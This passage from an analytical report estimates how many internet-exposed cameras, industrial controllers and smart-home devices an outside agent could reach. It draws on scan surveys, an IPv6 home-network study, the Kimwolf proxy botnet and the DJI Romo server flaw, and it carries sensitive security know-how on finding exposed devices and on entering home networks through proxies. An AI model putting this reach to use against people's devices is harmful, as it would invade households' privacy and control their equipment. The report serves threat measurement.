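The gap between Bitsight and Mysterium is harder to explain, since both covered web pages as well as RTSP. More likely than a real halving of open cameras in a year is that Bitsight's fingerprints recognised many cameras for which the public index held no image. Cruz found about 14,000 open cameras in the United States alone, while 17% of Zukas's feeds, or about 3,700, were there, and a fall of almost three quarters in one country in a year is hard to believe. In *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet*,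 Cruz told 404 Media that the real number is "practically impossible" to know, because there are so many models and each needs its own check.

For cameras from the Chinese maker Dahua, the number counted as open depends heavily on the test used. Zukas, who relied on stored images, calls them effectively never open and gives a rate, apparently for this brand, of 0.0004%. That would be about a dozen feeds even if all three million exposed devices were Dahua's. Censys read a setting in which the cameras record whether viewing needs a login, and its *Hunting Cameras in the Dark* (2026) reports over 680 open Dahua feeds worldwide.

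None of the surveys shows how many owners would object to the exposure. Cruz points out that some people stream beaches or birdhouses on purpose. Zukas flags a block of 961 feeds, over 4% of the total, on a cloud service in Mexico that looks like gateway equipment rather than cameras in homes.

All three companies gain from alarming numbers because they sell security products. Bitsight monitors exposed systems for its customers, Mysterium sells a VPN and Modat sells access to its scanning platform. But their counts of open cameras are fairly conservative, because the researchers didn't try any passwords and so left out cameras that still use the default password printed in the manual.

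Modat's descriptions are less careful. Modat begins its report by stating that most of its nearly one million services have no authentication, but only 8,074 produced a picture without a login. In a June press release, Modat (2026) wrote that 797,153 hosts had an "open stream" alongside a maker's login page. According to the full report, these hosts had an RTSP service and a login page from the Chinese maker Hikvision, which does not show that the streams were open. A reader of the press release could overestimate the number of streams viewable without a login by a factor of almost 100.

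### Open, exposed and installed cameras

Zukas's figures give the most direct estimate of the share of exposed cameras that are open, which is 0.73% (21,786 out of three million). The true share is slightly lower because there are "more than" three million exposed devices.

Modat's percentage depends on which services are counted. Its 8,074 open services are 0.83% of the full 973,819, which looks similar. When the researchers checked again, 854,997 services were still reachable, and 477,539 of those had a video stream that software could decode. The open services are 0.94% of the reachable ones and 1.7% of those with a decodable stream. The 1.7% figure is probably the closest to a rate for cameras, since it excludes services with no video to show, but it still includes other video equipment. Only 4% of Modat's services had a recognisable product name, and more than a third of those were not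 cameras.

The share of exposed devices that are open also varies widely between products. In Zukas's data, it was 0.06% for Hikvision devices, 27.1% for cheap recorders built around HiSilicon chips, and 45.6% for computers running an old program called webcamXP. Hikvision and Dahua together account for the three million exposed devices, so they pull the worldwide average down. Zukas credits both makers' low rates to requiring owners to set a password before first use. A country where people mostly buy cheap recorders could have an open share many times the worldwide average.

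Three million exposed devices would be 0.25%, or one in 400, of the estimated total of about 1.2 billion installed cameras. This understates the share of cameras whose pictures are exposed, because many of the three million are recorders with several cameras attached. If, say, half were recorders with eight cameras each and the rest were single cameras, 13.5 million cameras would be exposed, a little over 1%. There is about one feed open to anyone for every 55,000 installed cameras.

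These shares are small because most cameras are behind NAT and their owners connect to them through a cloud relay. Exposure is therefore a small part of r for cameras, although it is the part with the best data.

### Exposed actuators

Surveys of actuators mostly cover industrial and building equipment, because it uses protocols that scanners can recognise. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, reports about 180,000 exposed addresses a month in 2025, across 15 such protocols. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.) Around half used Modbus, the most widespread protocol for industrial sensors and actuators, or Niagara Fox, which runs heating, lighting and similar systems in large buildings. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 hosts in early 2026, over 40,000 of them in the United States. Around 70% of the 134,000 were on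 consumer or mobile networks, because many pump houses and substations connect only through a cellular modem.

Part of the difference between 180,000 and 134,000 probably comes from how the companies count. Bitsight counts every address it sees in a month, so a modem that gets a new address each week counts about four times. The two companies also cover different lists of protocols.

Exposed building equipment seems to outnumber exposed factory equipment. An earlier Censys study, presented in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*, found over 40,000 exposed control devices in the United States. Over half used building protocols, and about 18,000 were more likely to control industrial systems. The gap is wider in Britain, where *427 or 4 Devices* (Cheek, 2026), a study for the security company Flare, found 273 addresses with building automation and 26 with industrial controllers.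 Another 110 were cellular routers, which don't move anything themselves but often connect to equipment that does.

Censys found 5,219 hosts that identified themselves as Rockwell Automation or Allen-Bradley equipment, three quarters of them in the United States, according to VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* (2026). The count accompanied a government warning in April 2026 that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting such controllers.

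None of these surveys lists solar inverters, car chargers or robots separately. Some inverters use Modbus and may well be among the Modbus devices counted, but many Modbus devices reply without identifying themselves. Other inverters connect only to their maker's servers, so a scan cannot detect them. The share of industrial equipment that is exposed also cannot be calculated, because there is no good count of how much is installed. Umbelino instead divides each country's count of exposed devices by its industrial energy use, and acknowledges that this is a coarse substitute.

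An exposed industrial device is much more likely to be open than an exposed camera. Modbus has no login of its own, so a device that answers it will usually send data to, or take commands from, anyone who can connect. Durumeric and colleagues confirmed 42,000 live Modbus services in August 2024, nearly twice the number of open camera feeds that Zukas counted. Some of those services are decoys and others are meters with nothing to switch, so fewer than 42,000 are open actuators. Still, the public internet may have more machines that anyone can control than cameras that anyone can view, although far more cameras exist.

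The number of exposed devices can also change quickly. In October 2024 Censys found control screens that anyone could operate without a login, belonging to water systems in 268 American towns and cities. The US Environmental Protection Agency and state officials worked with the utilities, and over 97% of the screens came off the internet.

### Why microphones hardly appear in scans

Scanners recognise devices by protocol, and microphones have no common protocol equivalent to RTSP for video. Sound from a security camera usually travels in the same stream as the picture, so a survey counts the device as a camera without recording whether it captures sound. An earlier study by Bitsight counted "video- and/or audio-enabled" devices together. Most networked microphones are in phones, computers and smart speakers, which make outgoing connections and rarely accept incoming ones.

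Conference-room equipment is an exception because it is designed to answer calls. In a survey of about 3% of the internet, Rapid7 (2012) found 250,000 systems that used H.323, a protocol for video calls. Just under 5,000 were set to answer automatically, so a caller could have listened to the room without anyone there picking up. Scaled to the whole internet, that is about 165,000 systems, close to Rapid7's own estimate of 150,000. These figures are nearly fifteen years old and are weak evidence about the present, but the same method could still be used to count microphones that accept calls.

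### How scan counts go wrong

Umbelino and Cheek both measured exposed industrial and building equipment in Britain. Umbelino found an average of about 2,600 exposures in 2025, and Cheek found a total of 564 addresses in the summer of 2026. Umbelino counted each protocol at an address separately and covered more protocols, and Cheek discarded far more of the data.

Many of the excluded addresses belonged to honeypots, which are programs that security researchers run to imitate vulnerable devices and record attacks on them. Scanning platforms try to label honeypots, and Cheek used those labels along with some checks of the records. In all, Cheek excluded 466 of 1,030 British addresses (45%), compared with about 17% worldwide for the same fingerprints.

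No single correction to raw counts would work everywhere. For one maker of cellular routers, 15.6% of the Canadian results and 76.8% of the British ones were imitations, so a raw count would be 1.2 times the real number in Canada and 4.3 times in Britain. Results can even differ with the spelling of a product name. Some records gave a Schneider controller's model as "BMX P34 2020" and others as "BMXP342020". About 65% of the records with spaces passed the checks, and none of those without spaces did.

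Real hardware can also distort a count. Cheek removed 271 genuine cellular gateways because they all belonged to one hosting company, which used them for its own product. They would otherwise have made up almost a third of the British total, and because they were spread over 72 blocks of addresses, they could have been mistaken for 72 customers' sites.

Fingerprints cause some of the largest errors. Shodan listed 216,000 devices running CODESYS, a software system for industrial controllers, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only 2,600 of them. Shodan had counted replies from a certain port if they contained the words "operating" and "system", which appear on many ordinary web pages. Fingerprints can also miss many devices. Cheek found no Siemens controllers among 465,740 records when searching one platform by product name, but found 4,212 by searching for the text of the controllers'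 replies.

Cheek's title comes from a similar problem with Modbus. On one platform, a search for British addresses that respond to Modbus returned 427 results. On another, a search for the best-known Schneider products found four devices after exclusions. Most Modbus devices don't report what they are. This casts some doubt on the figure of 26 British controllers, which mostly covers devices that identified themselves. Some of the hundreds that didn't may also be controllers.

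When a company improves a fingerprint, its count can jump overnight even though no device has changed. Umbelino lists better probes as one possible reason national totals change, along with decoys and a vendor's growing sales in a particular country.

Changing addresses inflate a count more when it covers a longer period. A device usually has one address on a given day but may have dozens over a year, which is why Bitsight stopped using yearly totals to compare countries. Cellular devices also go on and offline, so a scan can miss them. One platform found 67 cellular routers on British mobile networks, but only six of them appeared anywhere in Cheek's main dataset, which came from another platform. Cheek suspects that the rest were offline when that platform scanned.

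Other errors make the count too low. Networks often block addresses that send many probes, so scanning harder can backfire, as Durumeric and colleagues note. Some countries also block foreign traffic. Only 39 organisations, covering 0.03% of the address space, have formally asked Censys to stop scanning them, but that figure excludes networks that block the scanner without telling anyone.

One address can also have many devices behind it. Modat found 358 open video streams at a single address, almost certainly from one recorder in a shop, with some streams duplicated. If all of them are in its total of 8,074, this shop accounts for over 4% of the open RTSP feeds Modat counted worldwide. A count by address would record it as a single device. At another address, Modat found a 32-channel recorder, the control panel of a car wash and live data from a water treatment system. A survey of cameras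 and a survey of industrial equipment could each report that address once, and neither would show all the equipment there.

### What a sample of 100 can show

Studying a sample takes less work than counting every exposed device. In *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data*, Williams and Koch (2026) took 100 hosts from Shodan, ten from each of ten countries. All the hosts answered at a port that internet providers use to manage customers' equipment remotely, so most were probably home routers. Williams and Koch counted the "risky" ports on each host, found country averages between 0.4 and 1.0, and concluded that exposure differs consistently between countries.

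With ten hosts per country, an average of 0.4 means four risky ports in total and an average of 1.0 means ten. If every country had the same true average of 0.7 and risky ports occurred at random, the ten measured averages would typically range from about 0.3 to 1.1, which is wider than the range Williams and Koch found. The exact spread depends on how often several risky ports occur on one host, but we can't conclude from these data that the countries differ.

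They also trained a model to predict which hosts had a higher-risk profile. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. If they tested it on 30 of the 100 hosts, the standard error would be about 0.09, so the result could easily be luck.

Taking ten hosts from every country is reasonable for comparing countries, but a worldwide estimate requires weighting each country by its number of exposed devices. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 is far too small for something as rare as an open camera. If 0.7% of exposed cameras are open, such a sample has about an even chance of containing no open cameras. Estimating that share to within about a tenth of its value would take some 14,000 cameras.

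### Estimating what every scanner missed

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. Laplace used a version of this method in 1786 to estimate the population of France, according to *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*.

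Two scanners can play the part of the two catches. Suppose scanner A finds 3,000 exposed cameras, scanner B finds 2,000, and 1,500 cameras are on both lists. A has found 1,500 of B's 2,000, or 75%. If B's cameras are typical of all exposed cameras, A has found 75% of the total too, so the total is

3,000 × 2,000 / 1,500 = 4,000

The two lists together contain 3,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 different cameras, so the estimate is that both scanners missed about 500.

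The formula assumes independence, meaning that a camera on B's list is no more likely to be on A's list than any other camera. This is rarely true, because some cameras are easier for any scanner to find. For example, if each scanner finds 90% of 2,000 cameras on common ports and 10% of 2,000 cameras on unusual ports, each finds 2,000 in total. The two lists have 1,640 cameras in common, so the formula estimates that there are about 2,440 cameras when there are 4,000.

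Capture–recapture also gives too low a total with real scanners. Durumeric and colleagues report that Censys lists 96% of the live services that Shodan lists. Applied to Censys's 730 million live services, that overlap would give a total of about 760 million. But their random scan across all ports suggested that Censys covers only 62% of services, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. The estimates differ because Shodan mostly covers popular ports, where Censys is also most complete, so the overlap greatly overstates Censys's coverage.

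The estimate can also be too high. If 300 of the 1,500 shared cameras changed address between the two scans, they would be mistaken for different cameras. The overlap would appear to be 1,200, and the estimate would rise from 4,000 to 5,000. The overlap would also be too small if the two scanners specialised in different products. The method also assumes that no devices come or go between the scans. For the British cellular routers, an overlap of six out of 67 implies that the main dataset had found only 9% of them. If the routers go online and offline, as Cheek suspects, an estimate based on that overlap would include many that were never online at the same time.

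Researchers can reduce some of these problems by running the scans in the same week, matching devices by something more stable than their address, and making separate estimates for common and unusual ports. With three or more scanners, they can also use statistical models that allow for some dependence between the lists. No version of the method can count devices that every scanner is certain to miss, such as a camera that accepts connections only from a country where nobody runs a scanner.

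The published camera surveys can't supply the overlap that the formula needs. Zukas collected only totals, so there is no list of the cameras Mysterium found to compare with another survey's. Bitsight and Modat scanned about a year apart, and many cameras would have changed addresses in between.

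## Devices behind home and office routers

Ordinary scanners cannot detect most household devices, because NAT stops a scan of IPv4 addresses at the router. But IPv6 works without NAT, so only the router's firewall, if it has one, blocks incoming connections. A compromised device inside the home can also contact other devices there directly, whatever the router blocks from outside.

### Homes on IPv6

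Rye and colleagues, who carried out the largest survey so far of IPv6 home networks, report that about half of Google's users now connect over IPv6. They first had to choose which addresses to probe, because trying every IPv6 address at 10,000 probes a second would take more than 10²⁷ years.

Between July 2024 and January 2026, researchers ran 34 time servers in 25 countries for the NTP Pool, a volunteer project. Computers and other devices contact such servers to set their clocks, and each contact reveals an address. The pool's operators did not want anyone to scan those addresses, because users might lose trust in the project. They let the researchers keep only the first part of each address, which identifies a large block that many customers may share. The researchers collected 13.6 million blocks, and a commercial database classed 8.8 million of them as home or small-business connections.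 Over 40% of those were in Japan and the United States.

The researchers divided each block into 256 pieces, each a common size for one home's allocation, and sent pings (packets that request a simple reply) to ten low-numbered addresses in each piece. Many networks assign low-numbered addresses, even to devices that also generate a random, hard-to-guess address. The researchers checked each address that replied for 30 combinations of port and protocol. They tried no passwords and honoured every request to stop scanning. They also notified a major router maker, which acknowledged that some of its products were affected.

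In total, 93.8 million addresses responded. Of these, 73.8 million were on the outer side of a router, and the researchers set aside another 5.1 million they could not place. The remaining 14.9 million were inside home networks, in 144 countries.

An address inside a home may belong to the router itself, because a router has an address on its inner side too. To estimate how often this happened, Rye and colleagues took 6 million pairs of inner and outer addresses from the same home and compared how many network hops each was from the scanner. In 65% of pairs the distances were equal, which suggests that both addresses belonged to the router. In 17% the inner address was one hop further away, as a device behind the router would be, and in 7% it was further still. In the other 12% it appeared to be nearer, so the method is noisy. If those proportions hold for all 14.9 million inner addresses,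 roughly 2.5 to 3.5 million were devices behind a router, and the paper's claim to reach "over ten million in-home devices" is right only if routers are counted as devices.

About 2.8 million of the inner addresses (18.7%) had a service that answered, compared with 4.7% of the outer ones. Rye and colleagues suggest that, after decades of NAT, makers of household devices assume that any connection comes from inside the home.

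### Printers, cameras, phones and lights

Some replies identified products that are clearly not routers.

| Device | Found over IPv6 | Found over IPv4 | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP printers | 45,129 devices | 4,130 on Shodan | Strangers can contact the printer's built-in web server |
| Dahua cameras | 4,659 addresses | None on Shodan with the same fingerprint | Strangers can load the login page |
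| Apple phones, tablets and TV boxes | 1,749 addresses | 850 in the researchers' own scan | The software version, but transferring data requires the owner's account |
| Nanoleaf smart lights | 802 devices | Not given | A page for uploading new software, which also requires pressing a physical button |

The printer count is the most reliable, because HP printers report a serial number, which makes it possible to remove duplicates. It is 11 times the number on Shodan once the researchers had cleaned Shodan's IPv4 data. Shodan first returned 39,733 replies, over 16,000 of which had one of three fake serial numbers. Without the cleaning, IPv4 and IPv6 would have looked about equally exposed.

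Only three HP printer serial numbers appeared in both the IPv4 and IPv6 scans. Capture–recapture would estimate 62 million exposed HP printers from that overlap, which is far too many because the two scans cover different populations. A printer is exposed over IPv4 mainly because somebody forwarded a port, and over IPv6 because a router has no working firewall. Since there is almost no overlap, adding the two counts gives a sensible minimum of about 49,000 exposed printers.

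The survey adds much less for cameras. Its 4,659 Dahua addresses equal about 0.16% of the three million exposed cameras and recorders that Zukas counted over IPv4. Other surveys find very large numbers of Dahua devices on IPv4, so the fingerprint probably fits only some models, and its lack of matches on Shodan is weak evidence. The 1,749 Apple addresses are a tiny fraction of the world's phones.

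The devices also cluster in a few places. Brazil had 69% of the Dahua addresses, and Saudi Arabia had 55% of the Nanoleaf lights. Among homes where inner devices were reachable and the router's maker was identifiable, a few manufacturers made many of the routers. ZTE made the most, at over 126,000. The default settings of a few manufacturers and internet providers probably determine most of this exposure. If so, one software update that turned on a firewall could remove tens of thousands of devices from the count.

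### A minimum number of devices that answer

Rye and colleagues call their results a lower bound. They probed a block only if a device in it had contacted one of their time servers, and they skipped any address that ignored a ping, although it might have answered on another port. They also scanned only from the United States. Some providers give each home a smaller piece of address space than the survey assumed, so the scan missed many of those homes. In a test on 1,000 blocks, the researchers tried the first thousand addresses in each piece, and 87.5% of the addresses that replied were among the first ten. Neither the survey nor this test could find a device that has only a random address. An attacker without the researchers' ethical limits could look for such devices by running a popular service and scanning every visitor's full address.

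Some internet providers reassign addresses as often as every 24 hours, which inflates the count because the same device can be counted more than once. For HP printers, duplicates made up about 8% of the addresses, partly because some printers had two addresses at once.

The survey also can't be used to calculate the reachable share r. It covered 2.25 billion pieces of address space, but nobody knows how many belonged to real homes, which is the number needed as the denominator.

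Even the raw count depends heavily on which addresses researchers probe. In *Analyzing IoT Hosts in the IPv6 Internet*, Jose, Saidi and Gasser (2023) probed 530 million addresses from a public list in 2022 and found only 36,400 hosts that used any of six protocols common in IoT, about 380 times fewer than on IPv4. According to Rye and colleagues, that list consists mostly of routers and public servers. Most of the apparent 77-fold rise over four years, from 36,400 to the later 2.8 million, comes from the change of method.

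A reply also does not show that an agent could control the device. The Dahua cameras showed a login page, and the survey did not test whether any of them would accept a default password. The strongest sign of usable devices was that over 10,000 inner addresses had remote-login software with known serious flaws, judging by its version number. Most of these ran a version from 2012. Rye and colleagues did not test the flaws, and some of those addresses may be routers.

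Few people seem to be watching for scans over IPv6. The researchers' IPv4 scans set off malware alerts, some within four minutes, but the same scans over IPv6 set off none.

### Kimwolf, a botnet that came in through proxies

A residential proxy service rents out home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. The service needs software on a device in each home. Some people install it knowingly, in exchange for a small payment or a free app. Others unknowingly install it with a phone game, and many cheap Android TV boxes come with it already installed.

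A proxy customer's requests are supposed to pass through the home device and out to the internet. Most proxy services refused requests for private addresses, to keep customers from reaching other devices in the home. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, told the news site Krebs on Security (2026) that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet bypassed that check in late 2025 at IPIDEA, the largest service. The proxy tracker Spur confirmed that IPIDEA and its resellers had allowed full access to the local network.

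Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* puts the number of infected devices above 2 million. It also reports about 12 million IP addresses a week, or about six per device, because home IP addresses change often. The Chinese security firm XLab, which estimated at least 1.8 million devices, warned that the infected TV boxes are never all online at once, because their owners live in different time zones and switch them off at night. After one takedown, Brundage saw Kimwolf recover from almost nothing to 2 million devices within a couple of days.

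Krebs on Security describes how attackers could infect devices behind a home router, even in a careful household. A guest joins the Wi-Fi with a phone that contains a hidden proxy app. Attackers rent the phone's connection and use it to search the home network. By the time the guest leaves, they have infected the owner's digital photo frame and TV box, although nobody had exposed either device to the internet.

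Kimwolf's total of 2 million infected devices doesn't show how often infections spread from one device to another in this way. About two thirds of the infected devices were TV boxes with no security, and many of those already ran proxy software. On those boxes, the attackers may have infected only the device they entered through. A typical TV box also has no camera or motor, so most of the 2 million would not count as sensors or actuators. Kimwolf is mainly evidence that attackers can get traffic into millions of homes with ordinary routers.

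### What a quarter of Infoblox's customers had

Infoblox, a security company, handles domain-name lookups for large organisations, so it can see the queries their devices send to find a named server's address. After Synthient published its research, Infoblox searched its records from October 2025 onwards for names that Kimwolf's operators used in their scans. Nearly 25% of its cloud customers had made at least one query for these names, and on the busiest day 8% did.

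According to Infoblox, this suggests that each of those customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf was using, perhaps an employee's phone. A query indicates an attempted scan of the local network. It doesn't show that the scan found a vulnerable device or infected anything, and in many cases Infoblox's filters blocked the response to the query. The company expected few infections among its customers, since most vulnerable devices are TV boxes.

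The 25% figure is also a share of organisations rather than devices. It shows that footholds in large organisations are common, but they could still be very rare among the devices there. Suppose each customer had 15,000 devices, the average among the Palo Alto Networks customers described earlier. If proxy devices occurred at random, one in about 52,000 devices would be enough for a quarter of the customers to have at least one.

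Spur found proxies in nearly 300 government networks, 318 utility companies and 166 healthcare organisations, according to a later article by Krebs on Security (2026). Spur's co-founder Riley Kilmer said the infected devices might be on separate parts of those networks, where local access "doesn't really mean much". For example, a proxy on a visitor's phone at a water company is little evidence that the pumps can be reached if they are on another network.

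### Patches and takedowns

Synthient warned 11 proxy providers on 17 December 2025. IPIDEA blocked access to local networks on 28 December. Oxylabs, another large provider, also blocked it but said it had no evidence of attacks through its network. Dozens of providers have since made similar changes, and Kimwolf has split into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

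Google and several governments also acted against the networks themselves. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) covers the removal of IPIDEA's domains in January. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes the operation against Kimwolf in March. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) covers the seizures of NetNut and Popa in July.

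| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported size | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | IPIDEA | Millions of devices | Google removed domains |
| March | Kimwolf and three other botnets | Over 3 million devices together | US authorities seized domains and servers, while Canada and Germany acted against the operators |
| July | NetNut | At least 2 million devices | The FBI and partners seized hundreds of domains, and Google disabled accounts |
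| November | XCPE | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | Google took legal action against domains and servers |

Adding these sizes together would count many devices more than once. XCPE, for example, installed software for several proxy services, including NetNut. A takedown also reduces the number of footholds by less than the full size of its target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that proxy operators bought capacity from competitors after losing devices.

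The patches stop paying customers from searching the home network at the providers that applied them. The proxy software remains on the TV box, however, and whoever controls it may still be able to contact other devices on the network. The number of homes an agent can enter therefore depends on what access it has. The patches have closed most of this route to agents that can only rent a proxy, but not to those working for a botnet operator.

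### How much devices trust their neighbours

An agent with a foothold in a network, meaning any device or program inside it through which the agent can send traffic, can reach most of the other devices there. How many it can use depends on what those devices require before granting access to another device on the same network.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems*, tested two smart plugs, a bulb, two cameras and a hub, all with default settings. After pairing with a device, the owner's app kept using the same login credential, which on each plug stayed the same through 120 commands. Credentials also remained valid after a router restart and a change of network address. Another computer on the same network could often control the devices by reusing an earlier login.

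Six products in one test home are too few to give a rate for all smart devices. The researchers also recorded traffic at the router, where they could observe messages between the app and the devices. A hijacked TV box might not be able to capture other devices' messages, so an attacker using one could have less success than the researchers did.

Finding the other devices on a home network is easier. *In the room where it happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied traffic between devices in smart homes and found that the devices exposed sensitive data to one another and used insecure protocols. Some phone apps collected this data and sent it to remote servers. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, said in NYU's *New research reveals alarming privacy and security threats in Smart Homes* (2023) that nearly any company could learn which devices a home contains. An agent with access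 to one device on the network could presumably do the same, and would then know which other devices were worth trying.

Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a login. These devices were mostly insecure TV boxes and were already part of a proxy network, so the figure would be far too high for an average camera or smart plug.

### The foothold multiplier

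Let w be the share of a home's sensors and actuators that an agent can use from outside, which is r × u in the general formula. Let v be the share it can use from inside. The foothold multiplier for that home is

M = v / w

If a share f of all homes contains a foothold and those homes are otherwise typical, the total number of usable devices rises by a factor of

1 + f × (M − 1)

In an invented example, a country has 1,000,000 homes with five sensors or actuators in each. From outside, an agent can use 1% of these devices, or 50,000. From inside a home, it can use 30% of the devices there, so M is 30. If the agent has a foothold in 2% of homes, the total rises by a factor of 1 + 0.02 × 29 = 1.58, to 79,000.

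M itself is unstable when w is small. If the agent could use only 0.1% of devices from outside, M would be 300, but the footholds would add 29,900 devices instead of 29,000. It is safer to report the number added, which is

homes with a foothold × devices per home × (v − w)

This formula counts homes, because a second foothold on the same network usually adds no devices. It also uses the average number of devices in homes that have footholds, which is probably higher than the national average. Suppose half the homes have two devices and half have eight, and the chance of a foothold is proportional to the number of devices. The average home still has five devices, but the average home with a foothold has 6.8. The 20,000 footholds then add about 39,400 devices.

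The real value of f is very uncertain. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a report by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group. If each of those 20 million connections were a separate home, about 15% of American households would have a foothold. If addresses outnumbered devices six to one, as they did for Kimwolf, the share would be under 3%. With the invented M of 30, these shares would multiply the national count by about 1.7 to 5.4, but only for an agent that could use all of those proxies to search the home networks behind them.

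*The Hidden Risks of Bandwidth Sharing* (Coppock, 2026) cites a survey in which 29% of American consumers said they had at some point installed an app that shares their internet connection. Many will have deleted the app since, so the survey doesn't measure the share of homes where such an app could give outsiders a way into the network today.

Some homes and offices put visitors or smart devices on a separate network, so an agent with a foothold on the guest network may reach none of the owner's devices. The multiplier is especially hard to estimate for offices. One infected phone could reach thousands of cameras, door controllers and thermostats on an undivided network of 15,000 devices, but might reach only a few printers in a well-divided building with as many devices.

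## Manufacturers' clouds and access that owners grant to agents

An agent can reach many devices that no scan detects, even when they are behind NAT and the agent has no prior access to the home network. Most smart-home products keep a connection open to their maker's servers, so a flaw in those servers can expose the devices in every home the maker serves. Owners also deliberately connect AI assistants to their lights, locks and cameras.

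### How a maker's server keeps customers apart

A robot vacuum reports to its maker's server every few seconds, and the owner's phone app reads those reports from the server. Many makers use a messaging system called MQTT for this. Each device sends its messages to a central program, the broker, under a label that identifies the device. The app subscribes to that label and receives the messages as they arrive. It also sends commands through the broker to make the device start, stop or turn.

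Before delivering any message, the broker should check that the app belongs to a real customer and that the device belongs to that customer. The first check usually uses a token, a long code that stands in for a password. If the maker leaves out the second check, any customer can read everyone else's messages. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the server decrypts each message and passes it to whoever asked.

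### Thousands of robot vacuums

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, found that a security failure at DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had given him access to thousands of other people's robot vacuums. Sean Hollister of The Verge watched him demonstrate the access, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reproduces Hollister's report.

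Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicates with its servers, and he built his own app. Although it logged in with the token for his own robot, thousands of other robots also responded to the app.

Within nine minutes of starting the demonstration on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop had listed 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries and collected over 100,000 messages. DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, brought the total to over 10,000 devices. Hollister then gave him the serial number of a robot that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

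The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of access than for others.

| Access | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Status reports from thousands of robots | Hollister saw them arrive |
| Floor plan of a stranger's home | Hollister saw one, and it was accurate |
| Live camera without the security PIN | Azdoufal showed it on his own robot |
| Driving other people's robots, and watching and listening through them | Azdoufal says he tested this with a friend, but DJI had blocked it before the demonstration |

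Later coverage often lost these distinctions. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026) and TechSpot all present access to every camera and microphone as established. They may well be right about the period before the fix, since DJI conceded a "theoretical potential" for access to live video. But the published tests of camera access involve only a handful of robots. A careful count would record that an outsider could read the status of 6,700 vacuums and, until DJI restricted access, could have used the cameras, microphones and wheels of up to 6,700.

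The fleet probably has more than 6,700 robots. Each robot reported every three seconds, so 6,700 robots online for the full nine minutes would have sent about 1.2 million messages, 12 times as many as the laptop collected. New robots were also still appearing on Azdoufal's map as Hollister watched.

### What the coding assistant contributed

Azdoufal chose the goal and supplied the token, and Claude Code did much of the technical work. He says he isn't a security professional, so the case fits Popular Science's suggestion that such tools let people with less technical knowledge exploit flaws. But it doesn't show how much difference Claude Code made. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* mentions two independent researchers who reported the same flaw through the company's reward programme, and an experienced person could probably have found it without AI.

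The agent profile was modest, consisting of one amateur with a coding assistant and a vacuum that costs about $2,000. He had no stolen passwords and no access to DJI's offices or staff. The only credential he needed was a genuine customer account with the maker, so a profile for this route should state whether the agent has one.

### DJI's response

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and began to fix it at once. It installed a first patch on its own systems on 8 February and a second on 10 February, so owners did not have to do anything. The first patch had not reached every server. DJI told Hollister that it had solved the problem the week before, but about half an hour later he watched the robots report in. By the next morning Azdoufal could no longer see any robots, including his own.

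DJI told The Verge that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later post, DJI said it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Some flaws remained after the two patches. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported on 17 February that at least one was still unpatched and that DJI had promised to fix it within weeks.

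DJI also lists three security certifications for the Romo, but a device can meet a standard while the server behind it gives strangers access.

The speed of the change matters most for a count. An outsider could use thousands of the robots one week and none of them by this method the next, although the robots stayed in the same homes. The size of the incident is also a poor guide to how hard it was to gain access. The Romo was a new product that DJI did not sell in the United States, and the same mistake by a maker with 10 million connected devices would have given access to about 1,500 times as many.

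### Dahua's relay in Ukraine

The break-ins to Dahua cameras that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in October 2026 also went through a manufacturer's cloud. Dahua's remote-access feature, Easy4IP, connects a viewer to a camera by its serial number. According to Antoniuk, CERT-UA warned that these numbers follow predictable patterns, so an attacker can guess them in bulk and learn which cameras are online. A camera is therefore at risk even if its serial number has never been made public.

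After finding a camera through the relay, the attackers still had to guess a weak password or bypass the login using flaws that became public in 2021 and remain in cameras with old software. Once in, they watched video, changed settings and created accounts for themselves. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine* (2026) reports CERT-UA's advice to turn off the relay feature where it isn't needed and keep the software up to date.

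Dahua's relay raises the reachable share r, but the takeover rate t still depends on each camera's password and software. *Operation CameraSwarm* (Hunt.io, 2026) describes an attack in the summer of 2026 that reached 283 Dahua cameras using only their serial numbers. At DJI, the missing check raised both r and u for every robot online.

### Counting fleets by their chance of failure

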